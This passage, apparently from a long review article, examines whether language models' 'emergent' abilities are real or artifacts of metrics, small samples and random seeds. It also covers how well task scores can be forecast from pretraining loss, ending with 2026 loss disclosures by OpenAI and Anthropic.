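| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The last task shows why the finding attracted attention. No GPT-3 model had beaten chance on it in the one-example test, and OpenAI's researchers had suggested that the models' design or training objective might be at fault. PaLM later beat chance without the changes they proposed, using about eight times as much compute.

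Some techniques followed the same pattern. Prompting a model to write out its reasoning beat ordinary prompting only above about 10²³ FLOP.

The charts make new abilities look more sudden than they are because each model family had few models. Gopher's second-largest model had 7.1 billion parameters and its largest had 280 billion. A score that rose steadily over that fortyfold gap would look like a jump.

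The scale at which an ability appears also depends on how developers train the model. Wei and colleagues note that the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models scored near chance on 14 of the more than 200 tasks in the BIG-Bench test collection. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters, less than half their size, did better on all 14. For similar reasons, *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024) treats emergence as a property of the combination of model, task, metric and prompt.

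### How steady progress can look like a jump

The best-known challenge concerns the metric. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue as follows:

1. Suppose that the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow.
2. The probability of the correct token, *p* = *e*^(−loss), then rises smoothly too.
3. Suppose that an answer has ten tokens and scores a point only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, the chance of a point is *p*¹⁰.
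4. That chance stays close to zero over a wide range of *p* and then climbs steeply.
5. The average number of wrong tokens, 10 × (1 − *p*), falls steadily over the same range.

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.6% | 4 |
| 0.70 | 2.8% | 3 |
| 0.80 | 10.7% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 34.9% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90.4% | 0.1 |

A short test makes the climb look even sharper. The model in the first row has a 55% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions, so it would probably seem to lack the ability. On 10,000 questions, it would get about 60 right.

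Scores on three-digit addition show how improvement can look sudden when only fully correct answers count. According to figures that Krakauer and colleagues cite, models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters scored 1%, 8% and 80%. If each answer has three digits and the errors are independent, the cube roots of these scores give the accuracy per digit: 22%, 43% and 93%. Per tenfold increase in size, the score rose about three times as much between the second and third models as between the first and second, but the accuracy per digit rose less.

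Multiple-choice scoring applies a cut-off rather than raising a probability to a power. A tiny shift in probability earns the full point if it puts the right option ahead of the others. The score on a whole benchmark jumps only if this happens on many questions at about the same model scale.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument by rescoring the answers of four GPT-3 models on two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped with model size. When they instead counted the tokens they would have to change to correct each answer, the same outputs improved steadily. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. The result is persuasive because only the scoring changed. But like the Gopher models, these four left a gap in size, here from 6.7 to 175 billion parameters, so the evidence for smooth improvement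 also rests on few model sizes.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" surveyed BIG-Bench and found that two metrics, exact match and multiple choice, accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities Jason Wei had listed for the benchmark. That share means little unless we know how often BIG-Bench uses those metrics. The survey's automatic test for emergence divides the total change in score by the typical change from one model to the next. It ignores how much the models differ in size, so a large size gap between two models in a family can register as emergence.

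Finally, the researchers produced sudden jumps on purpose. Small networks became steadily better at compressing and restoring photographs, but the ability seemed to appear suddenly when the researchers counted only the photographs restored to within a fixed error.

The paper says that language models may have emergent abilities and claims only that some reported ones look like products of the analysis. It also notes that token errors aren't independent. In an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Schaeffer went further than the paper and said that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

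### What a smooth measure can miss

For many purposes, the metric that shows an abrupt rise is the one that matters. A payment doesn't arrive if one of the ten digits in the account number is wrong. For someone who needs the whole answer to be correct, the rise from 0.6% to 90% is real, even though the metric argument explains why it looks abrupt.

Some tasks have no natural smooth measure. Wei and colleagues say that exact match is the only sensible metric for unscrambling a word. Proofs and programs are also hard to score smoothly, because one problem can have many correct answers. Comparing a model's proof with a reference proof token by token would penalise a valid proof that used a different method.

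A smooth measure can also improve while the ability stays the same. Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score to show that seemingly sudden gains by LaMDA models were gradual. For each question, this score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct values, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so lower is better. If a model picks one of four options at random and gives it a probability of 1, it scores 0 when it is right and 2 when it is wrong, an average of 1.5. Another model that always gives each option 0.25 scores 0.75. The second model's score is half the first's, although neither model identifies the right answer better than chance.

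In data from Wei and colleagues, larger models gave higher average log-probabilities to both right and wrong answers on three multiple-choice tasks, because their probabilities were less extreme. Accuracy rose substantially only at the scale where the two averages separated. Plotting only the right answer's log-probability would have shown a smooth rise and suggested that the ability was growing all along.

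Wei and colleagues had also found jumps with metrics that give partial credit for text, such as BLEU and ROUGE. This is weak evidence that the abilities themselves appear suddenly, because in simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, both metrics dropped steeply when the error rate rose slightly.

The argument depends most on its first step. Average loss can fall smoothly even when some skills appear suddenly, so researchers have to measure whether loss also falls smoothly on the tokens of a particular task.

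### Bends and cancelling trends

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of the same English and Chinese text. They tested the models repeatedly on 12 benchmarks and plotted the scores against pretraining loss.

On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exams called C-Eval, and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese. On these, all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. The threshold remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability of the correct option and the Brier score on the two sets of exams. The Brier score did fall before the threshold, but not below 0.75, the score of a model that gives every option the same probability.

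This is good evidence that the metric doesn't explain everything, but it shows a bend in the curve, with scores climbing gradually past the threshold. Du and colleagues also didn't try continuous metrics on the mathematics problems, where the answer has to match exactly. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their text and tokenizer.

Under one proposed definition, an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This treats a small model trained for longer the same as a large one trained briefly if their loss is equal, but it doesn't require the ability to appear suddenly.

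Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, explain the flat stretch before a rise differently. They tested 56 models on MMLU and sorted its 14,042 questions by difficulty. As models grew, scores on the easy questions rose, fell and rose again, while scores on the hard questions fell and then rose. Invented figures for four sizes show how the two trends can cancel:

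| Model size | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Second | 46% | 14% | 30% |
| Third | 42% | 18% | 30% |
| Largest | 60% | 30% | 45% |

One hard question asks which way heat doesn't flow under the second law of thermodynamics. The correct answer is "cold to hot without external energy". Smaller models gave it an average probability of 0.18, below chance, and gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would fit if the question had no "doesn't". They had learned enough to favor the wrong answer. On this account, models change throughout the flat stretch, but the changes don't show up in the average.

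Wu and Lo's method has weaknesses. They defined a question's difficulty by how the smaller models did on it, so those models' low scores on "hard" questions partly result from that definition. The 56 models also differ in more than scale. Cancelling can't replace the other explanations, because scores on MMLU and arithmetic still rose sharply when Wu and Lo used a continuous measure, and the rise became smooth only for a set of questions in Persian.

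### Models of the same size that differ

Nearly all of these charts show one training run per model size. A number called the seed sets each run's random starting parameters and the order of its data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at each size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

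At many sizes, the results split into two clusters, models that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and models that had not, with few in between. As size increased, the share of successful runs grew gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success once successes outnumbered failures.

Suppose the chance of learning a skill is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five successive model sizes. A developer who trains one model at each size might see two failures and then three successes, and conclude that the ability appears at the third size. With other random seeds, the jump could come at the second or fourth.

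Zhao and colleagues also found a real threshold. No model with a single layer learned to add longer numbers, however wide it was. Successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. A developer who trained only one model of each size would probably place the threshold too high.

The clusters remained when the researchers scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, which is a continuous measure, so the metric didn't create them. The researchers also reset the last layers of two Qwen2.5 models and retrained them with 80 seeds on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When a tenth of the text was MMLU, runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups, one of which almost never gave a valid answer. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reliably performed at about chance or better. Ordinary training loss showed no such split.

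The Qwen result has more to do with the format of an answer than with knowledge of the subject. Zhao and colleagues believe that learning the format causes the jump in MMLU scores in general, but experiments by Du and colleagues count against this. The same models that were stuck at chance on MMLU improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with a similar format.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside models at the moment an ability appeared. They used saved versions of Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. Some of the smaller models never learned it, while all ten seeds succeeded at both 160 and 410 million parameters. Within a run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply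 between one saved version and the next. The timing varied by seed, but larger models learned earlier on average.

At the same moment, several attention heads stopped spreading their attention evenly and began to look for the earlier copy, as induction heads do. Baherwani and colleagues took the model from just before the jump and replaced the attention patterns of 16 heads with those from just after it. This recovered most of the gain, so the new patterns explain much of the jump.

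They also trained a one-layer transformer on an artificial task in which each output depends on three of 16 input digits. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped each time the model found the right digits for another output. When the researchers biased the model's attention towards the right digits from the start, it learned smoothly and almost at once, so the difficulty lay in finding those digits.

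These are sudden changes in a continuous quantity with a known internal cause. However, they happened during the training of small models on very simple tasks, and the main tests used a single prompt per task. They also count against the idea that size creates the ability, because some small models learned the same patterns, though larger ones learned them earlier and more reliably.

### How small gains make long tasks possible

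As with the ten tokens, if a single error ruins a task of *n* steps, the chance of success is *p*^*n*, where *p* is the accuracy per step. The length of task a model completes at a success rate *s* is therefore *n* = ln *s*/ln *p*. For *s* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, *n* is −0.693/−0.01005, or about 69 steps.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 |
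| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

Each tenfold cut in a model's error rate per step lets it complete tasks about ten times as long. If its accuracy on each step rises from 99% to 99.9%, progress would seem to have stopped on a test of single steps, but the success rate on a 200-step task rises from 13% to 82%.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw this contrast and test how far the formula holds. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so it isolates the ability to keep carrying out a plan.

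Among seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, all but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, even though the smaller ones could do each step. Yet even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, was getting the total right less than 50% of the time within 15 turns. Under the formula, that implies an accuracy of at most 95.5% per step, well below its first-turn score, so its accuracy per step must have dropped as the task went on.

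Sinha and colleagues found two reasons that accuracy falls as a conversation gets longer. The first is length itself. Accuracy fell even when they replaced the model's earlier answers with correct ones, though this drop largely disappeared in models with more than 200 billion parameters. The second is earlier mistakes. When they inserted wrong answers instead, later accuracy fell further, including in larger models. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text also continues a pattern of mistakes. Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before each answer didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

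Self-conditioning can't directly affect the formula's prediction, because the formula treats the task as failed after the first mistake. It does matter for real work in which a model could recover. If a model makes an error in 1% of steps but corrects nine out of ten errors, the rate of lasting errors is 0.1%, and the feasible length rises from about 69 steps to 693. A model that repeats its mistakes instead of correcting them loses this gain.

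The assumption of independence can also fail because errors cluster. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, cites evidence that failures concentrate at particular stages and that measurable signs precede them. Clustering can make the formula too pessimistic. If a model has a 98% chance of getting each step right in half its tasks, and is always right in the other half, its average accuracy is 99%. The formula then predicts 37% success over 100 steps. The actual rate is 57%, because many of the errors fall on tasks that would have failed without them.

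Written reasoning let models add far more numbers in a single turn. When they had to answer immediately, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, couldn't add more than six. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176 at an accuracy of at least 80%, and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. These models are from 2025, and the task is artificial. Real tasks have steps of unequal difficulty and often several good plans, so the formula is more useful for explaining why progress can look abrupt than for calculating the length of a particular task.

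### Which meanings survive

The claim that small models lack an ability holds only for a stated training method, prompt and set of training runs. PaLM succeeded where models more than twice its size failed, and some small Pythia models learned what others of the same size didn't. The single-layer transformers show that minimum sizes do exist, but the smallest model that can do a task in a published chart may be far larger than the minimum.

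Some sudden improvements are real. Exact-match scores and performance on long tasks can jump while the accuracy of each step rises gradually. Skills can also appear abruptly within a training run, even when measured on a continuous scale. But the evidence doesn't support a general rule that scaling produces sudden abilities, since most of the benchmarks that Du and colleagues tested improved steadily from the beginning.

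Whether a new ability is "unpredicted" depends on what researchers knew as well as on what the models did. Researchers would have seen no warning in the flat average on MMLU, but they could have seen scores changing if they had sorted the questions by difficulty. Where outcomes fall into two clusters, as in Zhao and colleagues' results, even a perfect forecast could give only the odds that a particular model will learn the skill.

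The claim that larger models have qualitatively new abilities is the hardest to test, and jumps in scores are poor evidence for it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump persists under other metrics, groups of questions and prompts, and then looking for a mechanism that differs in kind from the one in smaller models. The changed attention patterns in Pythia explain a jump, but they aren't a different kind of mechanism, because some of the smaller models have them too.

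Llama uses the same groups of neurons for sums and for questions about months. These groups come closer to what Krakauer and colleagues ask for, since they fit the conditions of novel bases and generalisation. But the experiments covered only one model, so they don't show whether this organisation arises with scale or whether much smaller models have it too.

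## Predicting a particular ability from loss

An ability that looks sudden on a chart of scores may still be predictable from loss. A developer could use a scaling law to forecast the next model's loss, then check what models with that loss can do. This works only if models with equal loss have equal capabilities, a claim that Lourie and colleagues call the "perplexity-capability correspondence" in their work on small-scale experiments.

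Even if models with the same loss perform equally well at a task, that isn't enough for a forecast. Suppose all models with a loss of 2.0 play chess equally well, and so do all models with a loss of 1.8. If nobody has trained a model with a loss of 1.8 yet, we still don't know how well it will play. To forecast that, we also need a curve relating loss to score that continues past the models already measured.

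### Models compared at equal loss

*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test on six models from OPT, Meta's family of open models. The models had 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and the test used versions saved at different points in training. A small model near the end of its training can have the same perplexity as a large one near the start, so the two can be compared directly. Each version answered questions from 74 multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench after seeing two worked examples.

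When Xia and colleagues plotted the average score against perplexity, the curves for the six model sizes largely overlapped. When they plotted it against training compute, the curves separated, and the smaller models usually scored higher for the same compute. Perplexity was a better guide to the average score than size or compute.

The models differed on some text, though. Xia and colleagues also generated text by choosing tokens that a small model favoured and a large one did not. The results were grammatical but strange, such as a sentence that begins "Fortunately" and then says that the day wasn't all that great. Early in training, all the models assigned such text increasing probability, but the larger ones later began to assign it less. An average over 74 tasks could also hide differences on single tasks. All six models had the same training text and tokenizer, and Xia and colleagues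 warn that the relationship may be less clear among models that don't share these.

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested that condition on more than 6,000 saved versions of models. They changed the training text, tokenizer, design, size and training settings, and plotted each model's loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. The curve moved a long way when they changed the training text, but barely moved when they changed the size or replaced a transformer with Mamba, a design that doesn't use attention. The correspondence therefore seems to hold among models trained on the same text, which rules out many comparisons between developers or generations of models.

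Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the loss on correct answers rather than the share of questions answered correctly, and the first doesn't always predict the second. One Mamba model never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, although its loss on the correct answers followed the curve closely. Predicting whether a model will pass the test therefore also requires a way to convert that loss into a score.

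### A forecast in two steps

*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows how to predict task scores from loss for two open models in the OLMo 2 family. One had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens of text, and the other had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 5 trillion. The researchers based their predictions on a "ladder" of 16 small models, with between 190 million and 1.3 billion parameters and between 20 and 200 training tokens per parameter. Training the whole ladder took less than 1% of the compute used for the two large models.

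The link between size and score is what they call task loss, the penalty for the text of the correct answer divided by its length in bytes. One question, for example, describes a dog running around to avoid a bath and asks what its owner does next. The task loss covers only the words of the correct option, in which she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. The forecast then joins two fitted curves:

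1. Task loss depends on parameters and tokens through the Chinchilla formula, with new constants for each benchmark.
2. Accuracy depends on the task loss *L* through an S-shaped curve, *b* + *a*/(1 + *e*^(*k*(*L* − *L*₀))). Here *b* is the score of a very weak model, *a* + *b* is the highest possible score, *L*₀ is the loss halfway up and *k* is the steepness.

On four of eight benchmarks, including MMLU, the forecasts for both large models were within 2 percentage points of the actual accuracy. The average error across all eight was about 4 points. When Bhagia and colleagues predicted accuracy directly from parameters and tokens, without first predicting task loss, the average error was more than 30 points.

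The forecasts were least accurate on ARC-Challenge, where they missed by about 17% of the actual score. The first curve overestimated the large models' task loss, so the second underestimated their accuracy. Benchmarks whose results fluctuated most between the last few saved versions of a ladder model also tended to be the hardest to predict.

The shape of the second curve poses a different risk. The table shows two invented curves for a test with four options per question, both rising from 25% to 100% accuracy. Curve A has a steepness of 6 and its midpoint at a loss of 0.7, and curve B has a steepness of 4 and its midpoint at a loss of 0.5.

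| Task loss | Accuracy on curve A | Accuracy on curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 27.0% | 27.9% |
| 1.1 | 31.2% | 31.2% |
| 0.9 | 42.4% | 37.6% |
| 0.7 | 62.5% | 48.3% |
| 0.5 | 82.6% | 62.5% |

A researcher whose small models all had losses between 1.1 and 1.3 could hardly tell which curve was right. The curves differ by less than one point in that range, but by 20 points at a loss of 0.5. The forecast becomes reliable only when some of the small models are already on the steep part of the curve.

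Bhagia and colleagues chose tasks and a format that made this more likely. They left out two benchmarks with noisy results. They scored each option by the probability the model assigned to its text, because models can't reliably answer with a letter such as "C" until they have several billion parameters. Their forecasts are impressive for the amount of compute used, but they concern abilities that the small models had already begun to show.

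### The probability of wrong answers

Schaeffer's earlier work attributed many sudden jumps to the choice of metric. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examines why scores are harder to predict than loss by following the calculation of a multiple-choice score step by step. The calculation starts with the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, then divides it by the total probability of all the options offered. The model earns the point if the correct option has the highest probability.

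As with "like" and "love" in the chocolate sentence, the result depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the correct one. A correct option with a probability of 0.4 is chosen if the three wrong options have 0.2 each, but not if one of them has 0.6.

The researchers examined five model families and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely the score followed training compute across the models in a family. On ARC-Challenge, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the logarithm of the correct answer's probability. The proportion fell to 40% when they divided that probability by the total for all the options, and fell further when they used accuracy. The Brier score, which had made some jumps look gradual, didn't restore the correlation.

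Wei and colleagues had found that larger models tend to give more probability to wrong options as well as right ones. But among questions where the correct answer had the same probability, the probability of the wrong ones differed by several orders of magnitude.

These correlations are for single questions, whereas a benchmark score adds up hundreds or thousands. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the fluctuations don't simply cancel, because whether a small shift in probability between two wrong options matters depends on how close they are to the right one. The OLMo forecasts show that the total can still be predictable within one model family. But taking the wrong options into account doesn't necessarily help. When Bhagia and colleagues did so in the OLMo forecasts, by replacing task loss with a different measure, their relative error on MMLU rose from about 1% to about 20%.

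### How often a clean trend appears

Researchers who report a successful forecast may have picked tasks that suit the method. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) avoided this in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* by examining all 46 tasks from an earlier study by Samir Gadre and colleagues. On 18 tasks (39%), the score improved smoothly and lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, the score got worse as loss fell, changed direction, fluctuated heavily, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then climbed along an S-shaped curve.

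The result also depended on which text the researchers used to measure loss. Gadre's team trained some models on C4, a collection of web pages, and others on RedPajama, a more varied collection. At equal loss on C4, the two groups did equally well on HellaSwag, the benchmark with the dog. At equal loss on program code, the models trained on C4 did much better on it. This may be because a model trained on little code can have a high loss on code and still predict what happens when someone tries to wash a dog. On a test of questions about conversations, changing the text used to measure loss changed which group seemed better.

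The 39% figure is not a general estimate of how many abilities are predictable. Lourie and colleagues compared ten of the tasks with results from a second set of models, and some of the trends changed. Scores on one commonsense test rose and fell in the first set but followed a clean curve in the second, where the questions had a different number of options. On a test of yes-or-no questions, the first set showed a trend, but the second did not because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. Some irregular trends therefore come from the experimental setup, but a developer with only one set of small models may not know which.

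### Newer ways to forecast scores

Most of these studies use multiple-choice tests, but people mainly want models to write things. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast whether models would solve mathematics problems when they had to write their own answers. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, 128 school problems and 128 competition problems. They measured pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct.

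They fitted the formula −ln(pass@*k*) = *E* + *c*/*C*^α, in which *C* is training compute, and used models trained with less compute to predict the one trained with the most. On the school problems, the forecasts became reliable only when the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. The error in −ln(pass@*k*) then levelled off at around 10%, for both 1 and 100 attempts. If the true success rate were 5%, a 10% error either way would put the forecast at 3.7% or 6.7%.

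A second formula, with separate terms for parameters and tokens, fitted the same models more closely than the first but predicted the largest model only about as well. A third formula used the probability that a model gives to a correct worked solution. Its constants were stable even when the researchers fitted it to models with a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute, but its forecasts were not clearly better either.

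The fitted limits are a reason for caution about these formulas. With one attempt per problem, *E* is about 2 in the first formula and 3.87 in the second. Taken literally, these values mean that no amount of compute could raise the success rate on school problems above 14% (*e*^−2) according to the first formula, or 2% (*e*^−3.87) according to the second. The formulas can give similar predictions for the next model even though their limits differ sevenfold. Neither limit would apply to a developer who used better data or added post-training.

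Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, include post-training by estimating what score developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. They collected results on six benchmarks for about 7,000 model versions. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve that 98% of models should fall below. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curve was at 83% for a test of following instructions and 54% for the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark.

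Zhang and colleagues fitted the lines to models from one period and tested them on models from the next. On four benchmarks, the share of new models below the line stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This means that up to 4% of the new models beat the line, when only 2% should have, not that the line was within 2 points of the right score. Across all six benchmarks, the S-shaped line missed the intended share by an average of 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute, so the test doesn't strongly favour the compute-based forecast.

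On the mathematics benchmark, later models kept scoring above the line. Base models scored far below it on that benchmark, but were already close to it on a test that relies heavily on knowledge. Pretraining compute therefore leaves much of the attainable mathematics score undetermined.

Hu and colleagues, who had objected that averaging over tokens hides information, trained a small neural network on 144 published training runs. For a new run, the network uses the benchmark scores from the first 20% of training and the model's probabilities on 256,000 separate tokens to predict the later scores. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points. S-shaped curves based on average loss had an error of 3.56 points, even though they used the true future loss.

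They also tested versions of the network with less information:

| Information about loss | Average error on HellaSwag (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None, only earlier scores | 0.92 |
| Earlier scores and average probability | 1.79 |
| Earlier scores and separate token probabilities | 0.51 |

On eight of ten well-known benchmarks, the network predicted better with no information about loss than with the average loss. A model's own earlier scores were the better guide, which counts against treating average loss as a summary of capability. However, the method needs the first fifth of the training run it is predicting, so it can't forecast a model whose training hasn't started.

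### A reported ceiling on mathematics questions

Loss would be of little use for predicting ability on a task where loss keeps falling but the score never rises. *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (Javier Marín, 2025) reports such a case. Marín tested OPT and Pythia models with 70 million to 30 billion parameters on 250 mathematics questions from MMLU. Accuracy stayed between 19% and 20% at every size, below the 25% expected from guessing, while loss on the questions fell by 31%. On ordinary arithmetic, accuracy rose from 2.4% to 31%. Marín concludes that making these models larger than 1 or 2 billion parameters brings little benefit on knowledge-intensive tasks.

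The result shows that loss can fall over a wide range of model sizes without MMLU scores improving, but calling this a "ceiling" overstates it. Du and colleagues found that models in other families also stay near chance on MMLU until their loss is low enough, and then improve. Chinchilla, which has the same basic design as these models, scored far above chance on the full test. Marín ran his experiments in January 2024 on models that were already old, and he notes that current ones are considerably more complex.

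The measurements are also unreliable. A model that guessed on 250 four-option questions would usually score between about 20% and 30%, so a score of 19% or 20% is barely unusual. In another of Marín's experiments, two of the same OPT models scored 44% and 50% on MMLU questions before he had changed anything in them. Such a large difference from the earlier scores suggests that the choice of questions or the set-up had a strong effect.

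### One factor or several

If a single underlying factor determined all benchmark scores, one number could summarise a model's capability. In the simplest version, a model's score on test *j* is *a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ*g*, where *g* measures the model's general ability, and *a*ⱼ and *b*ⱼ describe the test. As long as every *b*ⱼ is positive, a model with a higher *g* does better on every test. If one model is better at programming and another at history, by more than chance would explain, *g* alone can't explain their scores.

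In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found that a few capability measures could represent existing models' published scores on standard benchmarks. Within each model family, training compute accounted for more than 90% of the variation in these measures. Families differ in how much capability they get from the same compute, as LLaMA and the StarCoder programming models do. Using the capability measures instead of compute lets researchers combine data from such families and predict more complex abilities from simple benchmarks.

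A strong correlation between abilities within a model family is weaker evidence for a common factor than it may seem. Children's height and vocabulary both increase with age, so they correlate strongly among a school's pupils, but growing taller doesn't improve vocabulary. Similarly, a larger model with more training text may improve at history and at programming for separate reasons. Changing something other than scale is a better way to tell whether abilities depend on one another.

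In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) filtered a large web collection to keep the documents whose word frequencies best matched those in seven benchmarks. They varied the share they kept from 20% to 100% and trained models with 1.34 billion parameters on 70 billion tokens each. Models trained on stricter selections did better on the seven benchmarks, but the average score on four others showed no such trend.

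Size and compute were the same throughout, so the choice of text improved some abilities and not others. One general factor can't account for that, though it can describe most of the difference between a small model and a much larger one trained on similar text, because nearly all abilities improve together. Similarly, a single loss figure can summarize that broad improvement but can't show which abilities a change of text improved.

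### Gwern's argument

The writer Gwern Branwen rejected the use of loss to forecast abilities in an online debate in 2021. Another participant had pointed out that GPT-3's loss on a standard collection of newspaper text was only a year or two ahead of the existing trend, so the model shouldn't have been very surprising. Gwern's reply can be set out as follows:

1. A trend in loss tells us roughly when models will reach a given loss.
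2. Nothing in the number itself shows which abilities come with it. It isn't obvious why a model at 0.80 bits per character should be useful when one at 0.90 mostly isn't.
3. People learned which abilities came with which loss only after they had trained the models.
4. So the trend couldn't have told them when a model would learn new tasks from a few examples, or when one will be able to break into computers.

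Gwern also suggested that the loss curve is smooth because it averages hundreds or thousands of separate improvements, each following an S-shaped curve. The later quantization model explains the smoothness in much the same way. OpenAI's recent list of abilities by loss level doesn't refute the argument, since it describes models that already existed.

One reply compares loss with the density of transistors on a chip. Moore's law, the observation that this density doubles about every two years, gave people good reason to expect computers to keep becoming much more useful, although nobody could have derived the smartphone from it. This is a fair defence of watching the loss curve, but anyone who makes it is conceding that the curve doesn't identify particular abilities.

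The better reply to Gwern is that researchers can measure the link between loss and a particular ability. The OLMo forecasts used such measurements and came within 2 points on half the benchmarks, using less than 1% of the compute. This reply holds for abilities that smaller models already show in part, but not when every existing model scores zero, because researchers then can't tell from the data where the steep part of the curve begins.

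Researchers can sometimes measure progress on a problem before a model first solves it. A model that never solves a problem still assigns some probability to a correct written solution, and Schaeffer and colleagues found a stable relationship between this probability and success rates across a very wide range of compute. The method requires a correct solution that someone has already written, so researchers can't use it for an open conjecture, which has no known proof.

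## How much of the improvement since 2022 came through lower loss

Most studies of loss and ability use small or open models, because the leading developers rarely publish their losses. OpenAI published theirs on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic did the same on 4 December. These figures give a rough check on how much of the improvement in commercial models since 2022 came with a lower loss.

### What OpenAI disclosed

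OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models, beginning with GPT-3.5. It tested every model on the same held-out sample of its own program code. Pachocki writes that the decision took some thought, because the numbers give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. He connects some of the losses with particular models or abilities, which overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists:

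| Loss | Perplexity | Model or ability |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 |
| About 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | First groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | "Further transformative capabilities", which Pachocki expects |

Pachocki acknowledges that the figures leave out whatever a model gains by writing out its reasoning. *Don't Worry About the Vase* notes that OpenAI also admits the sample of code is small. However, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that loss has stayed useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Once the best models answer nearly every question on a benchmark, researchers learn little from it, but the loss can keep falling until it reaches the floor.

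Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI, objected that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. His objection applies Gwern's 2021 argument to new data. It is correct about the first three rows of the table, because Pachocki filled them in after the models existed. The last row is a forecast, but it doesn't include a specific task, so almost any impressive result could seem to confirm it.

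The table also makes the link between loss and ability look stronger than it is. OpenAI released models with almost the same loss but very different abilities, so a given ability may not correspond to any one level of loss.

### Anthropic's curve

The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Kaplan published a loss curve running from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released.

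Anthropic also measured loss on its own code, so we can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, explains. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, finds that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than in OpenAI's data. This is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish account of METR's work.

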